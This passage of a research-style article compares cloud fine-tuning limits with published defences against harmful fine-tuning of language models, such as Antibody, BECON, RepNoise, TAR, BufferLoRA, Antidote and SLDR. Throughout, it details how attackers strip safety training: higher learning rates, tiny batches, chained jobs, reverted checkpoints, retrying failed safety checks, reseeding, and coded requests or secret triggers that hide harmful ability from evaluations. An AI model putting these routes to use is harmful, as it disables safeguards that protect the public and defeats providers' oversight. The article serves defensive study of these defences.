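Microsoft's automatic batch size avoids part of this problem. When the customer leaves the batch size to Microsoft, it is set to 0.2% of the number of examples, up to a maximum of 256. An upload of 1,000 examples gets a batch size of 2 and one of 10,000 gets 20, so both take 500 steps per epoch. Steps per epoch grow with the upload only above 128,000 examples, where the batch size reaches its maximum. A provider that enforced this rule and capped the epochs could limit the steps quite well. But Microsoft's customers can override the rule,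 as Bolli did with a batch size of 1.

Nebius's packing setting also changes the number of updates. Packing is on by default and can combine several short examples into one long sequence. If examples average 400 tokens, about 20 fit into the default length of 8,192 tokens, so 1,000 examples become 50 sequences. At a batch size of 8, an epoch then takes 7 updates instead of 125, assuming that each packed sequence counts as one item. Two customers with the same file, epochs and batch size could therefore make very different numbers of updates if only one uses packing.

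Price discourages some long runs. Amazon charges more for additional epochs because the model processes more tokens. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch adds no tokens, though a smaller batch produces more updates. An attacker who wants to move the weights further without paying for more tokens would change these two settings first.

### How the permitted ranges compare with the tests

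If Barking Iguana's figures are right, Nova has the tightest documented limits in the table. Its default learning rate is 1e-5, and it allows at most five epochs, a quarter of the standard research run. Its highest permitted learning rate is ten times the research value.

With 1,000 examples and the batch size of 16 used in the Antibody experiments, the longest run Nova allows would take about 313 steps. At Nova's highest learning rate, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps would be 0.031, about a quarter of the value for the run in which Antibody's protection began to weaken. Nova's limits would therefore keep this customer well below that value, but a customer with 4,000 examples could reach it. This estimate is rough because Nova's batch size and adapter scaling may differ from those in the experiments. It also assumes that Amazon runs Antibody's weighting during the job.

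BECON's open-weight learning-rate test fits Nova's limits well because it covers most of Nova's range of learning rates at five epochs. Amazon could repeat the test on an immunized Nova model, using the largest upload it accepts, and would then know fairly well what its customers could do with supervised training.

Some defences can fail even within tight limits. Vaccine and RepNoise failed in the Antidote experiments after one epoch at a learning rate of 1e-4, and Nova's limits would allow five epochs at that rate. A cap of 1e-4 is therefore little reassurance by itself, although a model with better safety training might resist harmful fine-tuning for longer.

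Customers might also accept limits like these with little complaint. In the example that AWS News summarizes, fine-tuning raised Nova Micro's score from 41.4% to about 97%. This shows that a short run can produce a large improvement, though not that five epochs are enough for every customer.

Nebius allows much heavier training because it requires only that the learning rate not be negative, though it describes rates from 1e-6 to 5e-5 as typical. Its maximum of 20 epochs matches the research recipe, but that does little to limit training when the learning rate has no upper bound. An experiment on a fixed range of learning rates therefore cannot cover every setting Nebius allows.

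Even Nebius's default learning rate is a problem for older defences. In the closest published test, the one for Patcher, the attacker trained all the weights at a learning rate of 1e-5 for 2,000 steps, and Booster and Vaccine gave no protection. A Nebius customer with 1,000 examples could run 2,000 steps by choosing 16 epochs and turning packing off. The batch size would be 8 instead of 4, but the attack would otherwise be much the same, and every value is within the documented limits.

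OpenAI's and Google's ranges can't be compared directly without their base learning rates. OpenAI's 50 epochs are well above the usual 20, though Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody and BECON for up to 100 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5.

### Training beyond a single job

Limiting each fine-tuning job does not limit the total amount of training if customers can fine-tune the resulting model again. Microsoft allows this for OpenAI models and calls it continuous fine-tuning. The second job starts from the weights that the first one produced, so an attacker who crossed half of a flat region in the first job could cross the rest in the second. If Microsoft capped each job at five epochs, an attacker could still train for twenty epochs by running four jobs.

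Microsoft also saves a checkpoint after every epoch and keeps the three most recent for deployment. A customer can start further training from any of them. This makes it easier to recover from a run that damaged the model's general ability, which is one of the outcomes that defences such as CTRAP and SEAM try to cause. An attacker could go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue at a lower learning rate.

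Google's customers can start a job from an open model they have already tuned or from a custom checkpoint. Google would control the job on its own machines, but the customer may have trained a custom checkpoint elsewhere with any settings, so the model might have lost its immunization before it reached Google.

Nebius lets customers download a job's checkpoints or send the finished model to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If Nebius later capped the learning rate, the cap would not affect models that customers had already downloaded.

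### Openly published base models

The example job in Nebius's guide tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta publishes for anyone to download. Google and Amazon also tune Llama models, as does Microsoft through managed compute. For these models, an attacker can avoid the service's limits by downloading the weights and training a copy elsewhere.

If Nebius immunized its own copy of Llama and fixed every training setting, its service might become quite safe. But an attacker could use Meta's original, which would not be immunized. If Meta immunized the model before publishing it, the attacker would have to overcome the defence but could choose their own training settings.

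Fixed settings can still be worthwhile for a service that hosts open models. They protect customers who upload harmful examples by accident, since those customers are not trying to get around the limits. They also make it harder for someone without the skills or hardware to train a harmful model, and reduce the number of harmful models the provider itself produces and serves.

Google and Amazon do not publish the weights of Gemini and Nova, so unless someone steals them, an attacker has to use a hosted service, whose limits apply to every user. Immunization with restricted settings could help most with models like these. But outsiders can't easily check how much protection the restrictions would give, because Google does not disclose its base learning rate and accounts of Nova's learning rate conflict.

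## What a provider can do when it does not fix the settings

A provider that lets customers choose the learning rate still owns the machines, writes the training code and holds the finished weights. It can limit how much training a customer gets, change how the model learns from an upload, repair the model afterwards or refuse to deploy it. Each option has drawbacks, and several require the provider to control something other than the learning rate.

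### Caps on the learning rate and total training

A provider can let customers choose their own settings but cap them so that every permitted choice lies in the range where it tested its defence. An experiment by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, suggests how much a limit on job size could achieve. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary safety training but no immunization, on data that was nine-tenths film reviews and one-tenth harmful examples. At 20 epochs and a batch size of 10, a job with 500 examples takes 1,000 steps and a job with 2,000 examples takes 4,000. The harmful score was 3.5 after the smaller job and 30.7 after the larger one, while accuracy rose only from 92.4% to 93.2%. Limiting customers with this task to the smaller job would therefore reduce their accuracy by less than a point. The larger job also contained four times as many harmful examples,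 so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference in harmful score.

Capping the learning rate reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. In the Antidote experiments on grade-school maths, a learning rate of 1e-6 left the plain model well short of its best accuracy and still did not keep it safe.

A cap on epochs or on the learning rate alone is easy to get around. A more useful limit applies to the total push on the model:

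total = sum over all steps of (α/r) × η

Here η is the learning rate at each step and α/r is the adapter's scaling factor. Booster's default run, at a constant rate, totals 2,000 steps × 1/8 × 1e-5, or 0.0025. A customer with the same adapter and a learning rate of 1e-4 would reach that total in 200 steps. The formula sums over updates, so a customer cannot get around it by copying examples or shrinking the batch. Totals are comparable only between adapters of the same rank.

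Two experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct show why the scaling factor belongs in the total. Both used 1,000 examples, a harmful ratio of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-5, with no defence. Zhang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and measured a harmful score of 5.4. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, trained for only three epochs and measured 75.2. Their scaling factor was 2, which is 16 times Zhang and colleagues' 1/8. The tasks, the moderation models and the parts of the network that the adapters covered also differed, so the scaling factor may not explain the whole gap. But a provider that capped only the learning rate and the epochs would have judged the three-epoch run to be the lighter one, although it was far more harmful.

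The total must also carry over between jobs. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept a previously fine-tuned model as the base for a new job, so a customer could get around a per-job limit by training the same model further in each new job. The total can start at zero for a job that uses the original model, because fine-tuning has not yet changed that model's weights.

Two runs with the same total can still have different effects. The provider would therefore need a separate limit on the learning rate, and would have to test short runs at the highest permitted rate as well as long runs at low rates.

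### Weighting examples during training

Antibody doesn't restrict the learning rate. It gives less weight to an uploaded answer that the model finds unlikely compared with a stock refusal, so the provider has to control the training code but not necessarily the rate. Each example's score r becomes a weight within its batch:

weight of example i = exp(rᵢ/τ) / sum over the batch of exp(rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch has 13 harmless examples with a score of 0 and three harmful ones with a score of −3, and τ is 1. The harmful examples then receive about 1% of the total weight, compared with 19% in ordinary training.

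The provider recalculates the scores with the current model at every step. As the model learns the customer's task, the harmless answers become more likely and their scores rise. But if the model starts to comply with harmful requests, the harmful examples gain weight too, which speeds up the damage. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues add a term to the earlier safety training that simulates a small harmful step and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

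Nguyen and colleagues tested the weighting only on a model whose safety training already included the flatness term, so the drop in harmful score from 13.0 to 4.4 does not show what the weighting would achieve alone.

Antibody's formula makes the weights in each batch add up to one. If the batch size is 1, the only example gets a weight of 1 whether it is harmful or not, and the weighted training becomes ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI lets customers choose the batch size, while Amazon fixes it for Llama 3.2. An upload that consists entirely of harmful examples causes a similar problem at any batch size, because there are no harmless examples to receive the weight. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 10 or 16 and harmful ratios of up to 0.25, so their results do not cover either case. A provider could compare each example with a fixed reference set instead of the other examples in its batch,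 but it would have to test that version separately.

### Temporary jailbreaking

Ham and colleagues make the model harmful before the customer's training starts. The provider trains an adapter, called BufferLoRA, on 5,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. During the customer's job, the provider attaches this adapter, keeps it frozen and trains a second adapter on the customer's data. With BufferLoRA attached, the model already predicts harmful answers well, so harmful examples in the data produce little useful gradient, while the second adapter still learns the task from the harmless ones. The provider then removes BufferLoRA and keeps the second adapter.

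Immunization is meant to keep the model where its loss on harmful answers is high and nearly flat, but a run with a high learning rate or many steps may reach a region where that loss falls steeply. With BufferLoRA attached, the loss is already low. The model has little left to learn from harmful answers, so in principle a higher learning rate should matter less.

A third adapter, ReinforceLoRA, strengthens refusals after the job. The provider trains it once, with BufferLoRA attached, to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. Adding it directly to the customer's adapter can damage the customer's task, so the provider first removes part of the overlap:

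final weights = original weights + ½ × [U + (I − αQQᵀ)R]

U is the customer's update, R is the safety update, I is the identity matrix, and QQᵀ picks out the part of R that lies in the output directions U uses. Here α is the strength of the correction, not LoRA's scaling constant. Ham and colleagues set α to 0.1.

On maths data with a harmful ratio of 0.1, BufferLoRA alone reduced the harmful score from 75.2 to 18.0, close to the model's score of 19.2 before any fine-tuning. The full method reduced the harmful score to 8.4 and raised accuracy from 68.4% to 77.5%. Without the overlap correction, the harmful score was 4.7, but accuracy was 74.0%.

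BufferLoRA still worked when Ham and colleagues changed the length of the customer's run, with a harmful score of 8.5 after one epoch and 9.3 after ten. They did not compare learning rates on the same task, although they used 1e-4 for film reviews and still measured a score of only 10.2. This is encouraging, but Security Vectors, an earlier defence based on the same idea, failed in Rosati and colleagues' tests when the learning rate rose from 3e-5 to 8e-5. A provider would need to run the same kind of test on BufferLoRA before letting customers choose the learning rate.

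Preparing the two reusable adapters took about 30 minutes on one GPU. A customer's job then took the same 3.93 minutes as ordinary fine-tuning, plus 15 seconds for the merge. The provider has to guard BufferLoRA, since anyone who attaches it to the model jailbreaks it.

### Repair after training

A provider can also let the customer's job finish and repair the result. It then needs access to the final weights but no knowledge of how the customer trained them. Antidote does this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. The provider runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight a score:

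score of weight j = |wⱼ| × average size of the input that wⱼ multiplies

A large weight that receives large inputs on harmful text gets a high score. The provider masks the highest-scoring fraction of the weights, setting them to zero.

When fine-tuning used film reviews, a harmful ratio of 0.2 and a learning rate of 1e-4, Huang and colleagues reduced the harmful score from 79.4 to 64.6 by pruning weights. Nearly two thirds of the answers were still harmful, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. When they pruned more, masking 25% of the weights, the harmful score fell to 57.0 and accuracy to 80.1%.

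The score does not separate harmful ability from general ability very well. When Huang and colleagues calculated it on harmless data instead of harmful data, the average harmful score after pruning was only 1.13 points higher. Much of pruning's effect may therefore come from removing weights that matter for almost any text, which would also explain the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues call Antidote "agnostic" to the training settings. Its procedure uses neither the learning rate nor the number of epochs, but its results still depend partly on the settings. On maths data, the repaired model's harmful score was 53.5 at a learning rate of 1e-7 and stayed between 65.3 and 68.8 at rates from 1e-5 to 1e-3, so heavier training left a more harmful model. Without repair, the score at those higher rates was between 77.8 and 80.1. The paper's text gives the average loss of accuracy as 0.38 points,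 but the averages in its table differ by 3.46 points (17.32% and 13.86%).

Even so, repair worked better than a strict cap on the learning rate in this experiment. Training at 1e-5 and then pruning gave 17.5% accuracy and a harmful score of 65.6, while limiting the plain model to 1e-6 gave lower accuracy and a higher harmful score.

Later tests gave more reason to doubt that Antidote works independently of the training run. Ham and colleagues measured a harmful score of 25.3 after repairing a model trained on 1,000 examples, and 56.7 after repairing one trained on 2,500 examples with the same harmful ratio. At a harmful ratio of 0.3, the score averaged 45.4 across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.8. A provider would have to test each repaired model before relying on the repair.

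SLDR retrains a small part of the model instead of deleting weights. To choose that part, the provider strengthens and weakens each layer of the original model by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model refuses harmless prompts that contain alarming phrases, such as "kill time". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strengthening layer 13 increased refusals most and strengthening layer 12 reduced them most. After the customer's fine-tuning job, the provider trains an adapter on just these two layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

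For each prompt, the provider compares the model's internal activations with those on known harmful and harmless prompts. It switches this adapter on only if the activations are closer to those on the harmful prompts. Otherwise, the customer's model answers without it.

On film reviews, SLDR reduced the average harmful score from 11.54 to 0.08 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 92.3%. The choice of layers seems to matter less than the brief retraining. On Mistral-7B, an adapter on the other layers reduced the score from 49.4 to 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the selected pair. The switching protects the customer's task. On news sorting, accuracy was 84.3% with it and 72.7% when the adapter was always on.

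Zhang and colleagues kept the customer's learning rate at 1e-5 in the LoRA experiments, so they did not test SLDR across the rates a customer might choose. In their most demanding test, which trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, SLDR's harmful score was 1.1, while two competing defences scored 47.7 and 51.1. This suggests the repair can undo much heavier damage than the default run causes.

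The switch is the weak point, because an unrepaired model answers any harmful request that the provider fails to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, SLDR scored 61.5. The original model did no better on these prompts (66.8), so fine-tuning did not cause the weakness. But a malicious customer could train a model to respond to requests in a code or an unusual language, then make harmful requests that way to avoid the switch.

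SLDR adds about 0.017 seconds to a request that otherwise takes 0.312 seconds. Each customer's model also needs its own recovery training, which takes about 200 steps at the default settings, a tenth of the length of the customer's own run.

### Screening and tests before deployment

Microsoft and OpenAI both describe checks that do not depend on the customer's settings. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before the job starts. The job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

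OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, harassment and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails. With a test like this, a provider can measure the model it is about to deploy instead of assuming that the customer's settings match a published experiment.

These checks can also help an attacker. Both companies tell customers which categories failed, and Microsoft does not charge for a failed job. An attacker could therefore keep changing the data and retrying until a model passes, unless the provider watches for repeated failures.

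Researchers have known for some time that screening alone is insufficient. In a 2024 policy brief, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported that ten explicitly harmful examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in two models. Screening should catch such examples, but the researchers also made training examples that were not explicitly harmful and that content moderation did not flag.

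Tests of the finished model have a similar gap. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) warns that a model may behave well under evaluation and reveal dangerous abilities only when the attacker uses a secret trigger. Defences that act during training may help because they do not require knowledge of the trigger. In one such test by Ham and colleagues, the harmful score was 73.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.8 with their method.

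A single test can also be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned checkpoints for how safety scores vary with the random seed and the number of epochs. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a model even though an earlier one trained with the same data, seed and settings had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Stricter thresholds would catch more harmful models but would probably also block more legitimate ones.

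The provider can keep checking for dangerous use after deployment. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company uses classifiers to look for dangerous requests to GPT-5 and later models, and how it can block users or whole organizations. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service covers GPT-4.1 models, so it is unclear from this description whether tuned models get the same monitoring.

### Whether immunization still adds anything

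Immunization adds most when another defence depends on the model's own refusals. In Antibody, the refusal term in safety training reduced the harmful score from 4.44 to 1.24 with the weighting already in place. The benefit was small with Antidote, where replacing plain safety training with Vaccine lowered the average harmful score after repair from 63.4 to 61.0. SLDR's score was already 0.08 without immunization, which leaves almost nothing to improve on that test.

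Immunization could interfere with temporary jailbreaking, because BufferLoRA works only if the provider can first make the model harmful, which immunization tries to prevent. When Ham and colleagues trained BufferLoRA on just 100 examples, it jailbroke the model weakly, and the final harmful score was 20.8 instead of 8.4. The provider could respond with more data or a higher learning rate, but the more easily this works, the less the immunization protects against a customer who does the same.

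Ham and colleagues also compared their method directly with immunization:

| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Vaccine | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Booster | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Ham and colleagues | 8.4 | 77.5 |

The gap is large, but it reflects more than the difference between the defences. The paper describes the immunized model as LLaMA3-8B, whereas the main experiments use the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the immunization runs started from the version without that training, that could explain much of their low accuracy. The provider's harmful examples also came from a different collection than the attacker's, and Ham and colleagues suggest that the immunized models had adapted too closely to the provider's examples. The criticism is fair because a real provider does not know what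 an attacker will upload, but it concerns the data more than the training settings.

Results from separate papers cannot settle the question. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that over 60% of 24 defences had been tested on a combination of datasets used for no other defence. A provider would learn more by running its own service with an immunized model and then with a plain one, and counting the harmful models that get past all its other checks each time. If the counts are about the same, immunization is not worth even a small loss of accuracy for customers.

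That comparison applies only while the provider keeps the weights. A customer who downloads a tuned model can exceed any cap, train without Antibody's weighting or BufferLoRA, retrain a pruned model, and leave SLDR's adapter off. The provider can no longer test the customer's later versions or block requests to them. The downloaded weights are still immunized, but the customer can try to remove the immunization using any training settings.

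## What protection remains when an attacker holds the weights

Once an attacker holds the weights, the only protection left is whatever the provider trained into them before release. In published tests, that protection often stops fine-tuning with few steps and a low learning rate, but it usually fails when the attacker uses more steps or a higher learning rate, which still takes little compute.

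### BECON against longer and faster attacks

Nguyen and colleagues immunized Llama-2-7B with BECON and, separately, with four older methods. They then attacked each model by training a LoRA adapter on harmful examples only. These are the harmful scores after runs of different lengths at a learning rate of 1e-5:

| Method | 5 epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
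| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

And these are the scores after five epochs at different learning rates:

| Method | 5e-6 | 1e-5 | 5e-5 | 1e-4 | 5e-4 | 1e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 28.5 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
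| RepNoise | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Vaccine | 0.9 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Booster | 1.0 | 1.4 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| BECON | 1.1 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 54.5 |

BECON resisted harmful fine-tuning almost completely for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. By 50 epochs, half of the model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful. Raising the learning rate to 1e-4 had nearly the same effect in five epochs.

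The two tables agree well when runs are compared by learning rate times number of epochs. BECON scored 27.5 after 20 epochs at 1e-5 (a product of 0.0002) and 34.3 after five epochs at 5e-5 (0.00025). Two runs, 50 epochs at 1e-5 and five epochs at 1e-4, have the same product, 0.0005. BECON scored 50.2 in the first and 47.9 in the second, while Booster scored 48.8 and 49.1. For these two defences, the total amount of training seems to matter much more than how the attacker divides it between learning rate and number of epochs. As a rough guess, BECON would probably score around 50 after 20 epochs at 5e-5, a combination missing from the tables, because the product is 0.001, the same as for 100 epochs at 1e-5.

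Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON "continues to resist many stronger attacks", meaning runs of 75 to 100 epochs and learning rates from 1e-4 to 1e-3, and that TAR and RepNoise degrade more under them. Their tables give this little support. BECON's harmful score is seven or eight points lower than those of the other two methods at 1e-4, but only two or three points lower after 100 epochs, and at 5e-4 it is the highest of the three. In any case, a harmful score of 50 would not reassure a provider that the model resists attack. The same passage more accurately concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

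The tables include no undefended model, so they cannot show exactly how much protection remains after the heaviest attacks. Most methods end up between 52 and 59, which suggests that an undefended model would end up in roughly the same range.

BECON also has no clear advantage over Booster, a method from 2024. Booster's score is lower at five of the six run lengths, and BECON's is lower at five of the six learning rates, but the gap is never more than a few points. BECON had a clearer lead in the fine-tuning-service test, where only one example in five was harmful. Its curvature terms, which Booster lacks, may help when most of the training data is harmless, but they seem to add little against an attacker who trains only on harmful examples.

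### What repeating an attack changes

Most of these scores come from a single random seed, which determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. RepNoise appears to beat BECON at 20 epochs and at a learning rate of 5e-5, so Nguyen and colleagues ran both methods again in those two settings with two more seeds:

| Attack | Method | First seed | Second | Third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
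| 20 epochs at 1e-5 | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs at 1e-5 | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| 5 epochs at 5e-5 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| 5 epochs at 5e-5 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise's good results came from a lucky first seed. RepNoise and BECON have almost equal means at 5e-5, but an attacker who tried three seeds and kept the most harmful model would reach 46.2 against RepNoise and 34.3 against BECON. BECON's consistency is therefore an advantage, at least in these two settings.

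Nguyen and colleagues also let the attacker train all the weights instead of an adapter. BECON's harmful score never rose above 5.9, and they conclude that the model "remains robust" under this kind of attack. But the attacker had only 100 harmful examples and at most five epochs. If the batch size was 16, as in their other experiments, the longest run had about 35 updates. Booster gave no protection against 2,000 updates of full fine-tuning in the Patcher tests. Since BECON and Booster perform similarly against LoRA attacks, a test of 35 updates is weak evidence that BECON would withstand a long attack better than Booster did.

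A test on dangerous knowledge is also encouraging but small. The provider first made Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, unlearn material related to biological weapons, and the attacker then tried to teach it back. After three epochs of relearning, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 26% to 51% with ordinary unlearning, but stayed at 26%, about what guessing would give, when the provider had added BECON's terms to the unlearning. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it. Sixty examples make only 15 updates per epoch at the settings Nguyen and colleagues used, so a determined attacker could train for much longer.

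### Six defences over 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Five of the defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and VAA, which concentrates safety training on the examples a model forgets most easily. The sixth was an unlearning method that they adapted to harmful answers in general.

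Zloczower and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at peak learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4. They tested six defences on four models at each learning rate, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way. The adapters multiplied the learned update by 2, compared with 1/8 in BECON's test, so these attacks were stronger than their learning rates suggest.

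At 21 points in each run, an automated judge rated the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the request. The model also answered 600 multiple-choice questions as a measure of general ability.

All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than they had been at release. The size of the increases is better evidence than this count, because even the smallest increase, 0.022, counts as a failure. The average increase was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made practically no difference after three epochs. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

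The defences also did little to delay the attack. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. The attack did not always reduce the model's general ability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on the general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception. The model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, whatever the learning rate. However, the defence had already reduced the model's accuracy to 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and the attack at the highest rate reduced it further to 37.8%. A provider would have to give up more than a third of the model's measured accuracy to get this protection. On Llama-3.1, VAA left the model almost as harmful after the attack as it was with no defence.

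Each run used one seed, so some of the differences between defences may be due to chance, as they were for RepNoise in BECON's test. The experiment used one harmful dataset, and Zloczower and colleagues chose several of the defences' settings using the same ability questions on which they later reported results. They did not test RepNoise, TAR or BECON. But chance is unlikely to explain large increases across four models and six defences, and the attack was an ordinary one that was not designed to exploit any defence's particular weakness.

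The attack also took little compute. In the *Jailbreak to Protect* experiments, three epochs on 1,000 examples took under four minutes with a model of similar size. At that pace, the 27,000 examples processed in 3,375 steps would take about 35 minutes. Longer answers or slower hardware could make the attack take several times as long, but anyone who can rent a suitable GPU could still run it. A defence that forces the attacker to train ten times as long would therefore add hours of training, which might discourage a casual user but hardly a determined one.

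### RepNoise's own account of its failures

When Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise in 2024, their main results looked very strong. Their attacks raised the harmfulness of an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the RepNoise model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. In these runs, the provider had trained the defence on the same examples the attacker used, but withholding whole categories of harm from the defence made little difference.

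The paper also describes how to break the defence. A learning rate of 3e-4 with 10,000 examples raised the score to 0.74. At 8e-5, the highest rate in the main results, training for two epochs instead of one was enough to break it. The outcome also depended on the random seed. At 8e-5, the defence survived three epochs with one seed but failed after one epoch with another. Rosati and colleagues write that they did not report averages over seeds because the method was so sensitive to them. They used the common default seed, 42, and did not pick it for its results.

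Changing the data was even more effective than changing the settings. After the provider had immunized a model with RepNoise only against harmful questions, an attacker who trained it to produce toxic text at a learning rate of 3e-5 reached a toxicity score of 0.63. The same attack on the undefended model reached 0.40, so the defence had made this weak attack more successful. Rosati and colleagues also found that training on 100 examples from HEx-PHI, a different collection of harmful questions, could break the defence in about 50 updates. The same training with 100 examples from the provider's own collection left the score at 0.06.

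An attacker with the weights can choose both the training settings and the data. A defence that takes 2,500 steps to break with familiar examples may take only 50 with unfamiliar ones, and the provider cannot know in advance which examples an attacker will use.

### The dispute over TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise and TAR using the models their developers had released. They began with the RepNoise developers' code, which presented the training examples in a fixed order. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most harmful result at learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5 was almost as bad as the undefended model's. They then replaced that code with a standard Hugging Face trainer, keeping the model, data and training settings the same. The attack succeeded more consistently,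 and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection.

TAR failed similarly. Its developers had used it to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowering the model's accuracy on relevant questions to about 25%, no better than guessing. They had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps did not restore the knowledge at all and that a third restored it partly, to about 45% accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks with five seeds, and the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%.

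A different learning-rate schedule made the attack much more reliable. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then kept it constant, whereas Qi and colleagues raised it over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it. With the original schedules, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and the resulting jumps in the weights seem to have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The slower increase avoided this. Part of TAR's protection therefore worked only against attacks that raised the learning rate too quickly, and a provider that tested only higher learning rates could have missed the attack that worked.

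In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the examples matters. They found that a Hugging Face component had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their test attacks had used only example orders that also occurred during TAR's training. After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The loss on the hazardous material stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs.

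Qi and colleagues describe the earlier version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, uses 500 by default, and averages each attack over three seeds. Across 26 attacks, average accuracy on the biology questions was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. That is a substantial effect within the stated limit, although some attacks did much better than the average. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

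Even the 500-step limit does not hold for every attack. In retraining tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a TAR model passed 60% accuracy on biology questions within 126 steps at every learning rate except the lowest. Their set-up differed from the one in the TAR paper, so both results can be correct. But an attacker can use whichever set-up works, so the 500-step figure describes the attacks that TAR's developers tried, not the minimum number of steps needed to break the defence.

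### Defences meant to ruin the attacker's model

Some defences let harmful training proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too incompetent to be of much use. The best argument for this approach is that more training should do more damage, whereas a defence that only slows the attacker fails once the attacker has trained for long enough. If the approach worked, the rising harmfulness in all 72 runs would not matter much.

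SEAM, which trains the harmful and ordinary gradients to oppose each other, is the most direct attempt to make a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. It also trains refusals and raises the loss on harmful answers, so it doesn't rely on self-destruction alone. Zloczower and colleagues describe SEAM but did not test it, so their results don't show whether the strongest version of the idea works.

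They did test CTRAP, which has the same aim. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy on the general questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, so the attacker still had a usable model. VAA caused a larger collapse, although it isn't designed to cause one. On Qwen3 at the same rate, accuracy with VAA fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, presumably because a broken model gives less useful answers of any kind. An attacker who saved checkpoints could go back to the one where harmfulness peaked, though the model might already have lost much of its ability by then.

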